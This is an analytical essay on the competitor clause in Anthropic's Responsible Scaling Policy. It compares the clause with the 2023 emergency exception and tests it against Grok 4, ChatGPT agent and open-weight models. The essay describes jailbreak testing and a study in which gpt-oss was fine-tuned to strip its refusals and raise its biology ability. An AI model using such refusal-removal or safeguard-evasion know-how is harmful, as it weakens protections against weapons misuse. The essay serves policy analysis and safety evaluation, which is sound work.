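# The clause that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards when a competitor lacked them

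## What Anthropic promised and where the exception stood

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary public policy in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, sets out how it will handle catastrophic risk from its own systems. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic issued the policy in September 2023 and has revised it several times since.

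From October 2024 to February 2026, version 2 of the policy contained a footnote about competitors, the competitor clause. Under it, Anthropic might lower the protections it required of itself if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of AI capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic dropped the clause when it rewrote the policy.

When Anthropic announced version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in October 2024, it said its core commitment was not to train or deploy models unless it had put in place measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presents the RSP as both an internal operating procedure and a prototype that other companies might copy and regulators might learn from. Anthropic thought the safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning, and wrote that it would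 advocate for the whole industry to adopt them. The competitor clause covered the case in which another developer had not adopted them.

### Thresholds and safeguards

A Capability Threshold was a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which existing protections would no longer be enough. The Required Safeguards were the stronger protections Anthropic then had to have in place. Anthropic graded these safeguards into AI Safety Level Standards (ASL Standards), a scale inspired by the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The scale starts at ASL-1, for systems as limited as a chess program. In October 2024, all of Anthropic's models operated under ASL-2.

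Each standard has two parts. The Deployment Standard covers what users, including Anthropic's own staff, can do with a model. The Security Standard covers theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone with stolen weights can run the model without any of Anthropic's controls.

Version 2.2 had four Capability Thresholds, two for weapons and two for automated AI research. A model crossed the lower weapons threshold, CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic worried that this would greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

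To judge whether a model had reached CBRN-3, Anthropic compared what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model against what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attacker had funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. Anthropic kept the baseline at 2023 to see how much risk the current generation of models was creating. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model in 2025, that model would not be part of the baseline, so its release could not by itself move one of Anthropic's models back below CBRN-3.

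Anthropic also promised to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless thorough testing showed that it was sufficiently far below. Testers had to use versions without the usual safety training, since an attacker might steal the weights or find a jailbreak that got around the model's refusals. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who was responsible for implementing the policy, made the final decision.

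The policy gave no number for "sufficiently far." One commenter under Anthropic's announcement complained that the first version had tied its triggers to test results, such as a model passing at least half of a set of tasks, whereas the new trigger came from an internal process that the policy mostly did not describe. The commenter took back some related criticisms after another reader pointed out that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive's role was to approve or veto a case that staff had already made. The complaint about vagueness still holds, and Anthropic more or less conceded it in the changelog, where it wrote that the science of evaluation was not yet mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer a model should have.

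Once a model had crossed CBRN-3, or Anthropic could not rule out that it had, both halves of the ASL-3 Standard applied. For deployment, Anthropic had to show that its system was robust to persistent attempts at misuse, with several layers of defence, red-teaming (testers playing the attacker), fast repair of any jailbreak, and continuing monitoring. For security, it had to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal model weights, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and states using broad, untargeted methods. State programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic were out of scope, and from May 2025 so were insiders with access to the systems that process model weights. Even so, the company expected the security standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees.

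Under the red-teaming requirement, testers had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to do catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools". Anthropic did not say whether a competitor's unprotected model would count as one of those tools. If it did, such a model would have made part of the ASL-3 Standard easier to meet, even without the competitor clause.

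### What followed if Anthropic fell short

Section 6.2 of version 2.2 covered the case where Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold and could not yet meet the ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic's general duty was to reduce the risk promptly to acceptable levels and keep it there until the full standard was ready.

Anthropic would first turn to interim measures. The chief executive and the RSO could approve substitutes that were faster or simpler than the standard itself, provided that they gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic could keep the model on the market while blocking some of its responses, using a weaker model for a risky subject, or making its automated monitoring more sensitive. For security, it could store the weights on an isolated network that was used for nothing else and met the ASL-3 Standard. The two officers had to share their plan with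 the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside Anthropic's management that the company consults on policy changes. Among substitutes that met the safety criteria, Anthropic would choose the one that disrupted customers least.

If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer one below the threshold in its place. The withdrawn model could return once Anthropic met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. For inadequate security, Anthropic would instead delete the weights, a harsher remedy because it permanently discards the product of the whole training run. Anthropic said it should rarely have to do either, given the interim options.

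Under the remaining provision, while Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 Security Standard for one model, it would not train others of comparable or greater capability. It would compare each new model with the earlier one during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. If the new model's Effective Compute, a measure that combines raw computation with improvements in algorithms, equaled or exceeded the earlier model's, Anthropic would pause training until it had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard and established that this was enough for the new model. Anthropic also promised to warn people inside the company that such pauses might happen.

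These provisions make up the pause commitment in version 2, and they are narrower than the word "pause" suggests. Training depended only on the security half of Anthropic's standard, so the company could miss the deployment half and keep training stronger models, although it could not release them without adequate protections. This makes some sense, because customers cannot misuse a model they have no access to, but thieves can still steal it.

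A reader of the October 2024 announcement raised a different objection, that interim measures allowed more or less indefinite deployment because Anthropic had made no provision for the ASL-3 Standard turning out to be unworkable. The reader is right that the interim measures had no deadline. How much that matters depends on whether one trusts the requirement that they provide the same assurance as the ASL-3 Standard. A substitute that protected equally well could stay in place without harm, but the chief executive and the RSO were the ones who judged whether it did.

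### Footnote 17

Section 6.2 does not mention competitors, so Anthropic could not use it to justify keeping an unprotected model on the market or continuing to train, no matter how reckless another developer became.

The exception appeared two pages later, in footnote 17, in the section on internal governance. Anthropic attached the footnote to its rule for changing the policy, under which the chief executive and the RSO propose a change, the Board approves it in consultation with the LTBT, and the company publishes the new text before the change takes effect.

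The exception covered a scenario in which another actor at the frontier of AI would "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a Capability Threshold without measures equivalent to the Required Safeguards, and so pose a serious risk for the world. Anthropic justified the exception on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", since a dangerous and poorly protected model would already exist or soon exist.

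Under the clause, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but it did not have to. If it did lower them, it had to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation that would reduce this risk to acceptable levels.

Applied to CBRN-3, the clause would have worked roughly as follows. Suppose another company releases a model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, and protects it badly. Anthropic has a model of similar ability and cannot yet meet the ASL-3 Standard. Without the clause, section 6.2 applies, and Anthropic must find an equally good substitute for the required protections or withdraw the model. With the clause, Anthropic may decide that a model past CBRN-3 now needs something weaker than ASL-3. If its existing protections meet that weaker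 requirement, section 6.2 does not apply. Anthropic would have avoided a pause by changing the standard that the pause commitment depended on, without having to suspend the commitment itself.

The footnote's placement suggests that Anthropic would have lowered its required safeguards by amending the policy, with the Board's approval and a published text, though Anthropic did not say so outright. It could already amend the policy under the same rule for any reason the Board accepted, so on this reading the clause added little to its formal powers. The clause was closer to advance notice of one circumstance in which the company might use them.

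Anthropic did not mention the clause in its announcement of version 2.0 or list it among the notable changes in the changelog. Even in 2026, Anthropic described the earlier policy as a commitment to reduce the absolute risk of its models (the risk they pose whatever others do) to acceptable levels, regardless of whether other developers would do the same. That is a fair description of the main text of version 2.2, but it omits footnote 17, in which Anthropic had expressly reserved the right to take other developers into account.

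### The versions and their dates

The competitor clause had a forerunner in the first version and a successor in the third. The effective dates below come from Anthropic's (2026) list of versions, except the date in the last row, which comes from the policy itself.

| Effective date | Version | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | Emergency exception: Anthropic could loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency |
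| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Competitor clause: Anthropic might lower the Required Safeguards because of another developer's conduct |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Replacement: an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | The appendix remains; the competitor clause does not return |

Versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025) kept the clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it with an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

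Version 3.4 is the latest known version, but it may soon be replaced. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing a TechCrunch report from early November 2026, reports that Anthropic is considering another update, this time to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which the company states, based on what it expects from future models, that it has met the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

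## The emergency exception in the first version, 2023

Version 1.0 of the policy also had an exception, but for a much rarer situation. The exception was in the main text, under the rule for updating the policy. Anthropic expected most updates to be small, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a set of tests, but it "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in "a situation of extreme emergency".

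"These restrictions" included Anthropic's commitments to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to protect them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. Anthropic also had to test its models after every fourfold increase in Effective Compute, and every three months. It could not release an ASL-3 model until world-class experts had tried to get seriously dangerous information out of it and failed. Anthropic did not say which of these rules it would loosen in an emergency, or for how long.

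### What counted as an emergency

Anthropic gave an example instead of a definition. In it, "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" is building increasingly capable AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely and imminent unless someone stops it.

A rogue state is only one kind of bad actor, so a company could qualify in principle. But it would have to be clearly bad, and a company that is merely careless or rushed does not obviously qualify.

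The catastrophe also had to be imminent. Elsewhere in version 1.0, Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A global catastrophe would presumably be worse, but Anthropic gave no separate figure for one.

Anthropic added in brackets that AI itself had to be helpful in the defence, which connects the emergency to the remedy. If a rogue state's AI were attacking computer networks, and a stronger Claude model could find and repair the weaknesses first, loosening the rules might save lives. If only sanctions or military force could stop the state, a stronger Claude would not help, and Anthropic would have no reason to loosen the rules.

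Anthropic would lower its safeguards only "in consultation with governmental authorities". It did not specify which government's, and the officials it consulted would have had no veto. Anthropic also promised to present "the compelling case" for its decision publicly "to the extent possible". That qualification makes sense when a hostile state is involved, but it let Anthropic decide how much to disclose. The exception was part of the update rule, so the Board would presumably have had to approve the change too, after consulting the LTBT.

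Anthropic wrote "such as" before its example, so its management could have argued that a quite different situation was also an extreme emergency. But the company would have had to make that argument to a government and, as far as possible, in public, and ordinary commercial competition is very different from the example.

### What METR advised

The idea of such policies came from ARC Evals, now called METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic thanked it in version 1.0 for substantial advice. A week after version 1.0 took effect, METR published its own explanation of these policies, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which it edited a month later after feedback from readers. In it, METR accepted that a policy might fail to reduce risk, or even increase it, if careful developers slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead.

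METR proposed that the policy let a developer keep scaling in some scenarios, if it believed that the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. Meanwhile, the developer should keep working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, itself included. It should tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was "no longer safe". It would still have to test rigorously for dangerous capabilities.

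Anthropic's exception follows this advice only in part. Both texts let a developer depart from its commitments when someone else's scaling is dangerous, and both involve governments. But METR's advice covered "incautious AI developers", which includes ordinary companies, and did not require the developer's own AI to help in the defence. Anthropic's exception was therefore harder to trigger, though it would have required less of the company once triggered. Anthropic had not promised to try everything else first or to admit that its own models had become unsafe, as METR wanted, and its "compelling case" for loosening its rules could have been flattering to the company.

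METR's conditions may also be hard to meet. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay an Anthropic employee published when version 3.0 came out in February 2026, argues that METR's passage overestimated how much testing would reveal about risk. The employee, who had worked with METR on the original idea, gives the ASL-3 protections as an example. Anthropic switched them on in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite running a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

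A developer in that position cannot honestly announce that its scaling is unsafe, because it does not know whether it is. This would have been harder under version 1.0, because Anthropic would have needed a compelling case that a global catastrophe was imminent, and the evidence would have come from another developer's models, which Anthropic might not have been able to test.

### The two texts side by side

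In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the emergency exception with the competitor clause. The clause is footnote 18 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and footnote 17 in version 2.2.

| Element | Emergency exception, 2023 | Competitor clause, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | An extreme emergency | No emergency needed |
| Other actor | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state | Any other actor in the frontier AI ecosystem |
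| Its conduct | Scaling recklessly | Passing a Capability Threshold, or being about to, without equivalent protections |
| Danger | Global catastrophe, likely and imminent | A serious risk for the world |
| Use of AI in defence | AI must be helpful | Not mentioned |
| Reason for acting | To help stop the catastrophe | Anthropic's added risk would be small |
| What Anthropic could do | Substantially loosen "these restrictions" | Lower the Required Safeguards |
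| Government | Anthropic consults authorities about the decision | Anthropic makes a case to the US government for regulation |
| Public statement | The case for loosening, as far as possible | The overall level of AI risk, including Anthropic's share |
| Internal approval | Board, after consulting the LTBT | Board, in consultation with the LTBT |

The 2023 exception required a catastrophe to be imminent, but Anthropic changed this in 2024 so that it was enough that another developer would imminently cross a threshold, which might happen long before anyone was harmed.

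The government's role changed just as much. Under the first version, officials would have had a chance to object before Anthropic loosened its rules. Under the second, Anthropic did not have to consult them before lowering its safeguards, but it had to lobby them for regulation if it did so. Anthropic separately promised to notify a US government body when a model needed more than the ASL-2 Standard, so officials might at least have known the model existed.

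The 2024 text is closer to METR's advice in that Anthropic now had to acknowledge the risk from its own systems, though it still did not have to say that its scaling was unsafe. METR also wanted a developer to exhaust advocacy for regulation before using the exception, while Anthropic promised such advocacy if it had used the exception.

The 2024 footnote was stricter in one way, because Anthropic had tied it to thresholds written down in advance, whereas an "extreme emergency" could be anything the company persuaded its Board and a government to recognise as one. Anthropic had set no threshold for cyberattacks, a capability it had only listed for further study. A rogue state that recklessly built an AI for devastating cyberattacks would therefore fit the 2023 example fairly well but fall outside the 2024 footnote, unless its system also crossed one of the other thresholds.

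### The change of reason

Under the 2023 exception, Anthropic would loosen its rules because doing so might help stop a catastrophe, and that help had to come from its own AI. In 2024 the company needed only to believe that lowering its safeguards would add little to an existing danger, even if it expected no such benefit.

The 2023 and 2024 reasons for lowering safeguards can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a rogue state's AI programme carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If Anthropic loosened its rules, it would add 2 percentage points of risk from its own models but cut the risk from the rogue programme by 5. The 2023 reasoning supports loosening, because the total risk falls from 10% to 7%. The 2024 reasoning does not clearly support it, because 2 points is not a small addition. Now suppose loosening would add only 0.1 points and would not reduce the rogue programme's risk. The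 2024 reasoning then permits lower safeguards, but the 2023 reasoning does not support them, because the total risk rises.

In version 1.0, Anthropic had rejected an argument very like its later one. It assigned safety levels by comparing a model's risk with a baseline, and said a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if, for instance, defences against biological attack improved or dangerous information became more widely available. But it refused to count the effects of other companies' language models, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each company could point to the others' dangerous models to excuse its own. Anthropic wrote that the catastrophic risk posed by other models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

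Anthropic kept part of this position in 2024, when it still used the 2023 baseline to judge whether a model had crossed the weapons threshold. But under the footnote, a rival's model could change what Anthropic had to do once one of its own models had crossed that threshold. This was a large concession to the argument Anthropic had rejected a year earlier, whether or not the added risk would have been small.

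### A commercial rival with weak safeguards

The two texts lead to different results when a rival's badly protected model helps novices with biological weapons. In this example, the rival is an ordinary company and nobody is known to be planning an attack. Anthropic again has a similar model and has not finished its own protections.

Under version 1.0 the exception almost certainly does not apply. The rival is careless and probably greedy, but it is not clearly a bad actor in the sense of a rogue state, and no global catastrophe is imminent. It is also hard to see how releasing a second poorly protected model would help anyone defend against the first. Anthropic cannot argue that its own model now belongs at a lower safety level because the rival has made the dangerous information widely available. It had ruled out counting other companies' models in this way. Anthropic therefore has to hold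 back the release until its deployment measures are ready, and pause training if its security measures are not. The only alternative is an ordinary amendment to the policy, which the Board could approve for any reason.

Under version 2.0, the same release could well be enough to let Anthropic lower its Required Safeguards without first consulting any government, provided the company judged that the release posed a serious risk to the world.

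This is probably the most important practical difference between the two texts, because a reckless rogue state on the brink of a global catastrophe is a remote possibility, while competitors with weaker safeguards are ordinary in a commercial market.

### What readers said in 2023 and 2024

Under version 1.0, losing a race to a competitor was not enough to invoke the exception. One commenter in 2023 read it more broadly, complaining that companies could break their voluntary commitments if they feared losing to a less safety-conscious competitor, and that Anthropic had included a clause allowing this. The complaint fairly describes METR's advice. The commenter thought Anthropic was right to admit that it would have to break its policy if a bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe, but objected mainly that supporters were presenting these policies too favourably and that policymakers would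 not notice how limited they were.

An Anthropic employee who had helped draft the policy, and had defended the approach in *RSPs are pauses done right*, replied that good policies of this kind were an effective way to bring about a pause. The employee agreed that stronger government measures would also be welcome, but did not address the exception.

Another commenter suggested instead that a company publish two policies, one for what it would do alone and one for what it would do if other developers agreed to the same rules. Readers could then have seen how much of the company's caution depended on its competitors. The employee doubted that antitrust law would allow such agreements unless the White House created an exemption.

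*On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a review of version 1.0 and of other companies' policies, focuses more on who would approve weaker commitments. It quotes Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind these policies, as saying that Board approval and publication were much better than nothing but that effective independent oversight would be better. The reviewer wanted that oversight for changes that weakened earlier commitments, but saw no need for it when a company made its policy stricter. Anthropic's emergency exception only partly met this demand, since governments could have given their views but would not have had a vote on the decision.

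When version 2.0 came out, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* compared the old and new wording. It accepted the idea behind the new footnote but said Anthropic should separate two situations that the footnote treated as one. In the first, Anthropic stays behind the frontier and adds little to the danger that others have created. In the second, Anthropic tries to win the race because it expects a worse outcome if someone else wins. The paper argued that adding little risk should not be the test in the second situation, because a responsible developer should then accept substantial risk of its own if this lowers the total. The 2023 exception rested on much the same logic, which Anthropic left out of the new footnote.

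The writer also found the promised acknowledgement too mild and argued that Anthropic should plan to sound the alarm. For example, it could state how many deaths per year it expected its decision to cause, so that the risk would sound unacceptable to anyone who did not believe that inaction was even more dangerous. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update answered several of the post's criticisms about how and how often the company tested its models, but did not address the footnote.

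The exception in version 1.0 was much narrower than the one in version 2. A rival that declined to make similar commitments would not have come close to triggering it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's staff claim that the policy "always" warned that Anthropic might revise away key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones, which is true of version 2 but not of version 1.0.

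## What another developer had to do to trigger the clause

Anthropic set out its thresholds and safeguards in some detail, but it did not define which actors footnote 17 covered, when an actor was "on track" to pass a threshold, what made its measures equivalent, or what posed a serious risk for the world. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive.

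### Which actors counted

An "actor" could be a company, a government laboratory or, arguably, a group that further trains a model someone else has published. Anthropic did not say how close an actor's models had to be to the best models for the actor to belong to the "frontier AI ecosystem".

CBRN-3 was a fixed level of ability, so a developer a year behind the leaders could still reach it later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, found it weaker than leading American models at software and cyber tasks, but better than earlier open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It would make little sense to exclude Moonshot AI from the frontier, as a strict reader might, because the existence of a better model doesn't reduce the help a novice could get with a weapon from a weaker one.

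Benchmarks and public releases show whether most companies count under the clause. They reveal nothing about a secret government project, and Anthropic might know little more about one than anyone else.

### Passing a threshold

Anthropic wrote its thresholds for testing its own models, and they are hard to apply to anyone else's. Anthropic can test a version of Claude without safety training, but normally can't get such a version of a rival's closed model. It would have to rely on the rival's published results or on tests of the public product, where refusals hide part of what the model can do. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough skill and computing power can remove the refusals and then test the model.

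Even then, an outsider would lack part of the definition. Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with bodies such as AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A developer without the list could not check its own model against it.

The public wording of the CBRN-3 threshold was also inconsistent. In the main text, a model crossed it if it could significantly help people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them. In the detailed appendix, help with any one of obtaining, producing *or* deploying them was enough.

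A bigger problem is that Anthropic did not say what standard of proof applied to a rival. It treated its own models as past the threshold whenever it could not rule this out. If it treated rivals' models the same way, the clause became much easier to use, because outsiders can rarely rule out anything about a closed model. The rule that strengthened Claude's safeguards would then have allowed Anthropic to weaken them. If "pass" instead required proof that a rival's model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic might have waited a very long time, given how much trouble it had getting such proof for its own models.

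The thresholds for automated research would have been even harder to apply. A model crossed AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and other companies do not know exactly what that work involves. AI R&D-5 required a dramatic acceleration of progress, which Anthropic put at roughly a 1,000-fold increase in one year in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model, compared with a previous average of about 35-fold. Anthropic had not finished specifying the safeguards for AI R&D-5 or for CBRN-4, the higher weapons threshold, so it had no complete standard for judging a rival's safeguards, and in practice the clause mostly concerned CBRN-3.

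### Using a forecast as the trigger

The words "on track to imminently pass" let Anthropic act on a prediction, even if the rival had not released a dangerous model or finished training one. Training a model and building its protections both take months, so a company that waits for a rival's release has little time to plan.

But Anthropic did not say how soon "imminently" meant or how confident it had to be. One possible guide is its own testing schedule, under which it reassessed its models after at most six months of accumulated improvements and forecast between tests how much their results would rise. It described these forecasts as informal and the underlying questions as open research problems. Forecasts about another company's unfinished model would be even less reliable, because Anthropic would not know that company's training plans or early test results.

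The best evidence would probably be the rival's own forecast. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary source, reports that OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it expected its next generation of models to reach a high-risk classification, which OpenAI calls High. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, which they could not have got otherwise, to create known biological threats. This is close to CBRN-3. By August 2025 OpenAI was treating one of its models, ChatGPT agent, as High. Anthropic could have cited OpenAI's forecast in June to call it "on track" to reach the relevant capability.

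Anthropic would also have needed to forecast OpenAI's safeguards. A developer often finishes its protections shortly before release, so a model in training may look unprotected even when its developer intends to protect it well. Anthropic could have misjudged the safeguards even if it was right about the capability, and it made no provision for restoring its own standards if that happened.

Two developers with the same clause could have triggered it for each other. Suppose both are about to cross CBRN-3 and neither has finished its protections. Each predicts that the other will release an unprotected model, so it lowers its own requirements. Both predictions then come true, although neither company had planned an unprotected release.

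### What made safeguards equivalent

"Equivalent" could mean the same measures or the same degree of protection, and the second reading fits the policy better. From 2024, Anthropic described the ASL-3 Standard mainly by the results it required, and asked for "equivalent levels of assurance" when it allowed different controls for trusted users. A rival could therefore use different methods if they worked as well.

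The evidence about another developer's protections against misuse would be much the same as for Anthropic's own Deployment Standard, and outsiders can gather some of it by attacking the public product. Security is much harder to judge because companies have good reason not to publish how they guard their model weights.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, compares Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI after all four had said their best models might have dangerous biology capabilities. It uses security levels from RAND, a research organisation, of which SL5 is the highest. The author thinks SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Google DeepMind claimed only SL2. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but didn't say which attackers it could keep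 out, and the author guesses that its security was slightly above SL2. xAI said its security could stop a motivated non-state actor, which the author finds very implausible.

CBRN-3 required both the security and misuse halves of the ASL-3 Standard, so on a strict reading a rival with weaker security failed the test, however well it prevented misuse. Google DeepMind might have failed on this reading, based on its own published claim. A company with ordinary security and reasonable intentions could therefore meet this part of the trigger, though Anthropic probably did not have such a company in mind when it wrote about actors that pose a serious risk for the world.

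In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from some insiders, so a rival with the same weakness could now count as having equivalent security. The blog post calls the exclusion dubious because it probably covers many employees, and an outside attacker can often hack an employee.

General safety rankings are of little use here. Fortune (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that none of the major ones adequately addressed the risks of advanced AI. That finding does not show which rivals fell below the ASL-3 Standard.

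Open-weight models are the clearest case, because one past CBRN-3 would almost certainly lack equivalent measures, whatever its developer did before release. Anthropic noted in the policy that a model might be unable to pass the ASL-3 red-teaming tests once its weights were public, because users can probably remove its safeguards by further training. The developer also can't protect the weights from theft after publishing them.

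### A serious risk for the world

Anthropic required that the other developer's conduct pose "a serious risk for the world", but gave no number or test for judging this. The phrase arguably added nothing, because Anthropic's reasons for setting the CBRN-3 threshold already implied that any badly protected model past that threshold was a serious risk.

If the phrase did add something, relevant evidence would include how many people could use the model and how easily. CAISI reported that a month after release, users had downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same stage and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Fewer downloads might suggest a smaller danger, though an attacker needs only one copy.

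A rival could not have known for certain whether it had triggered the clause, because it could not see Anthropic's forecasts and Anthropic had not promised to say who had triggered it or publish its evidence. Version 3.4 has other commitments that depend on competitors, and Anthropic admits there that it will often lack enough information to tell whether they apply and will have to use its best judgment. Footnote 17 contained no such warning, though Anthropic would have faced much the same difficulty in applying it.

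### Grok 4

xAI's Grok 4 is probably the closest that a closed model came to meeting the trigger. At its launch in July 2025, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called the model "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about new models on his weblog, pointed out that Grok 4 did not have a model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. Until then, outsiders had little on which to judge whether the safeguards were equivalent to anything.

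The card reports strong biology results. xAI removed the model's safeguards and gave it several tests. These included the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can troubleshoot complex virology experiments, and BioLP-Bench, which measures how well it can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, which introduces the VCT, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts in direct comparisons.

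| Test | Human experts | OpenAI o3 | Grok 4, developer version | Grok 4, web version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | 43.8% | 60% | 71% |
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4% | – | 47% | 44% |

xAI used only the VCT questions without images, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others. Still, they are far above the experts' average, and xAI named biology as its area of highest concern.

These scores do not prove that Grok 4 had passed CBRN-3. A model can answer hard questions about experiments without being able to guide a beginner through a year of laboratory work. xAI similarly said that high scores show a greater capability to enable weapons development but not necessarily a greater risk. OpenAI judged that o3 was below its High level even though it had beaten nearly all the virologists. But xAI also wrote that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for making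 biological weapons, which is close to saying that such models had crossed CBRN-3.

xAI did have safeguards. It trained Grok 4 to refuse harmful requests, repeated the refusal policy in the model's standing instructions, and used separate filters to block requests about biological and chemical weapons. When it tried thousands of harmful requests in several languages, the model answered almost none of them, and at most about 1% when xAI added jailbreaks. It did worse on AgentHarm, a test in which a model can carry out malicious tasks with software tools, where the rate was 14%.

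This falls short of what the ASL-3 Standard required. xAI's own jailbreak tests are weaker evidence than sustained attacks by skilled outsiders, and xAI did not report how well its filters worked or how quickly it could fix a jailbreak. The AI Lab Watch post calls xAI's claims dubious and notes that the model did not refuse direct questions about making sarin, a nerve agent, though it says xAI may have chosen narrow but effective safeguards. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) announced "a new and more robust input filter model", so the gap may have narrowed before Anthropic dropped the clause.

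xAI concluded that Grok 4 presented a low overall risk of malicious use. Anthropic did not have to accept that conclusion, and a reader who accepted the biology results but doubted the safeguards could reasonably have rejected it.

### ChatGPT agent

The capability question was simpler for ChatGPT agent than for Grok 4 because OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High. If a developer's own precautionary classification was enough, ChatGPT agent had passed a threshold very close to CBRN-3.

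OpenAI documented its safeguards for ChatGPT agent much better, however. Its plan relied on classifiers, which are models that detect and block dangerous outputs. The AI Lab Watch post calls the plan reasonable and the evidence that the safeguards were robust decent, though not a complete safety case. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard was meant to secure this sort of protection. The only plausible argument that ChatGPT agent met the trigger is that OpenAI disclosed much less about its security. That argument is weak because nobody outside the company could tell whether there was a security gap or how large it was.

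### Open-weight Chinese models

Open-weight models raise the opposite problem, because they clearly lack lasting safeguards but their ability is unclear. In August 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company studied how dangerous an attacker could make the model and whether the result would be more dangerous than what was already available.

They imagined a technically skilled attacker with several million dollars' worth of computing. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without much loss of ability. Then they trained it on biology problems while it used a web browser. They compared the resulting model with o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

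The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. The Chinese models were generally a little weaker than the retrained gpt-oss. Kimi K2 matched it on practical laboratory knowledge, DeepSeek's model was slightly worse at finding errors in protocols, and all three were within the margin of error on long written answers. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, DeepSeek's model with a browser scored about 3 to 5 points below the retrained gpt-oss. OpenAI had placed o3 below High, so the study suggests that none of the Chinese models had reached that level by August 2025.

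There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. OpenAI had an interest in it because the results helped justify releasing gpt-oss. The researchers also acknowledge that they underestimated what an attacker could get from the Chinese models, because they did not retrain them as they had retrained their own. Retraining had substantially improved gpt-oss on many biology tests, partly by removing refusals, so the real gap between the Chinese models and o3 may have been smaller than the gap in their scores.

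Developers of open-weight models might remove dangerous biology from the training data, a safeguard that users cannot simply switch off, but the study also casts doubt on this approach. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained without that reduction. More thorough filtering might work better, but this amount would not have counted as equivalent to the ASL-3 Standard.

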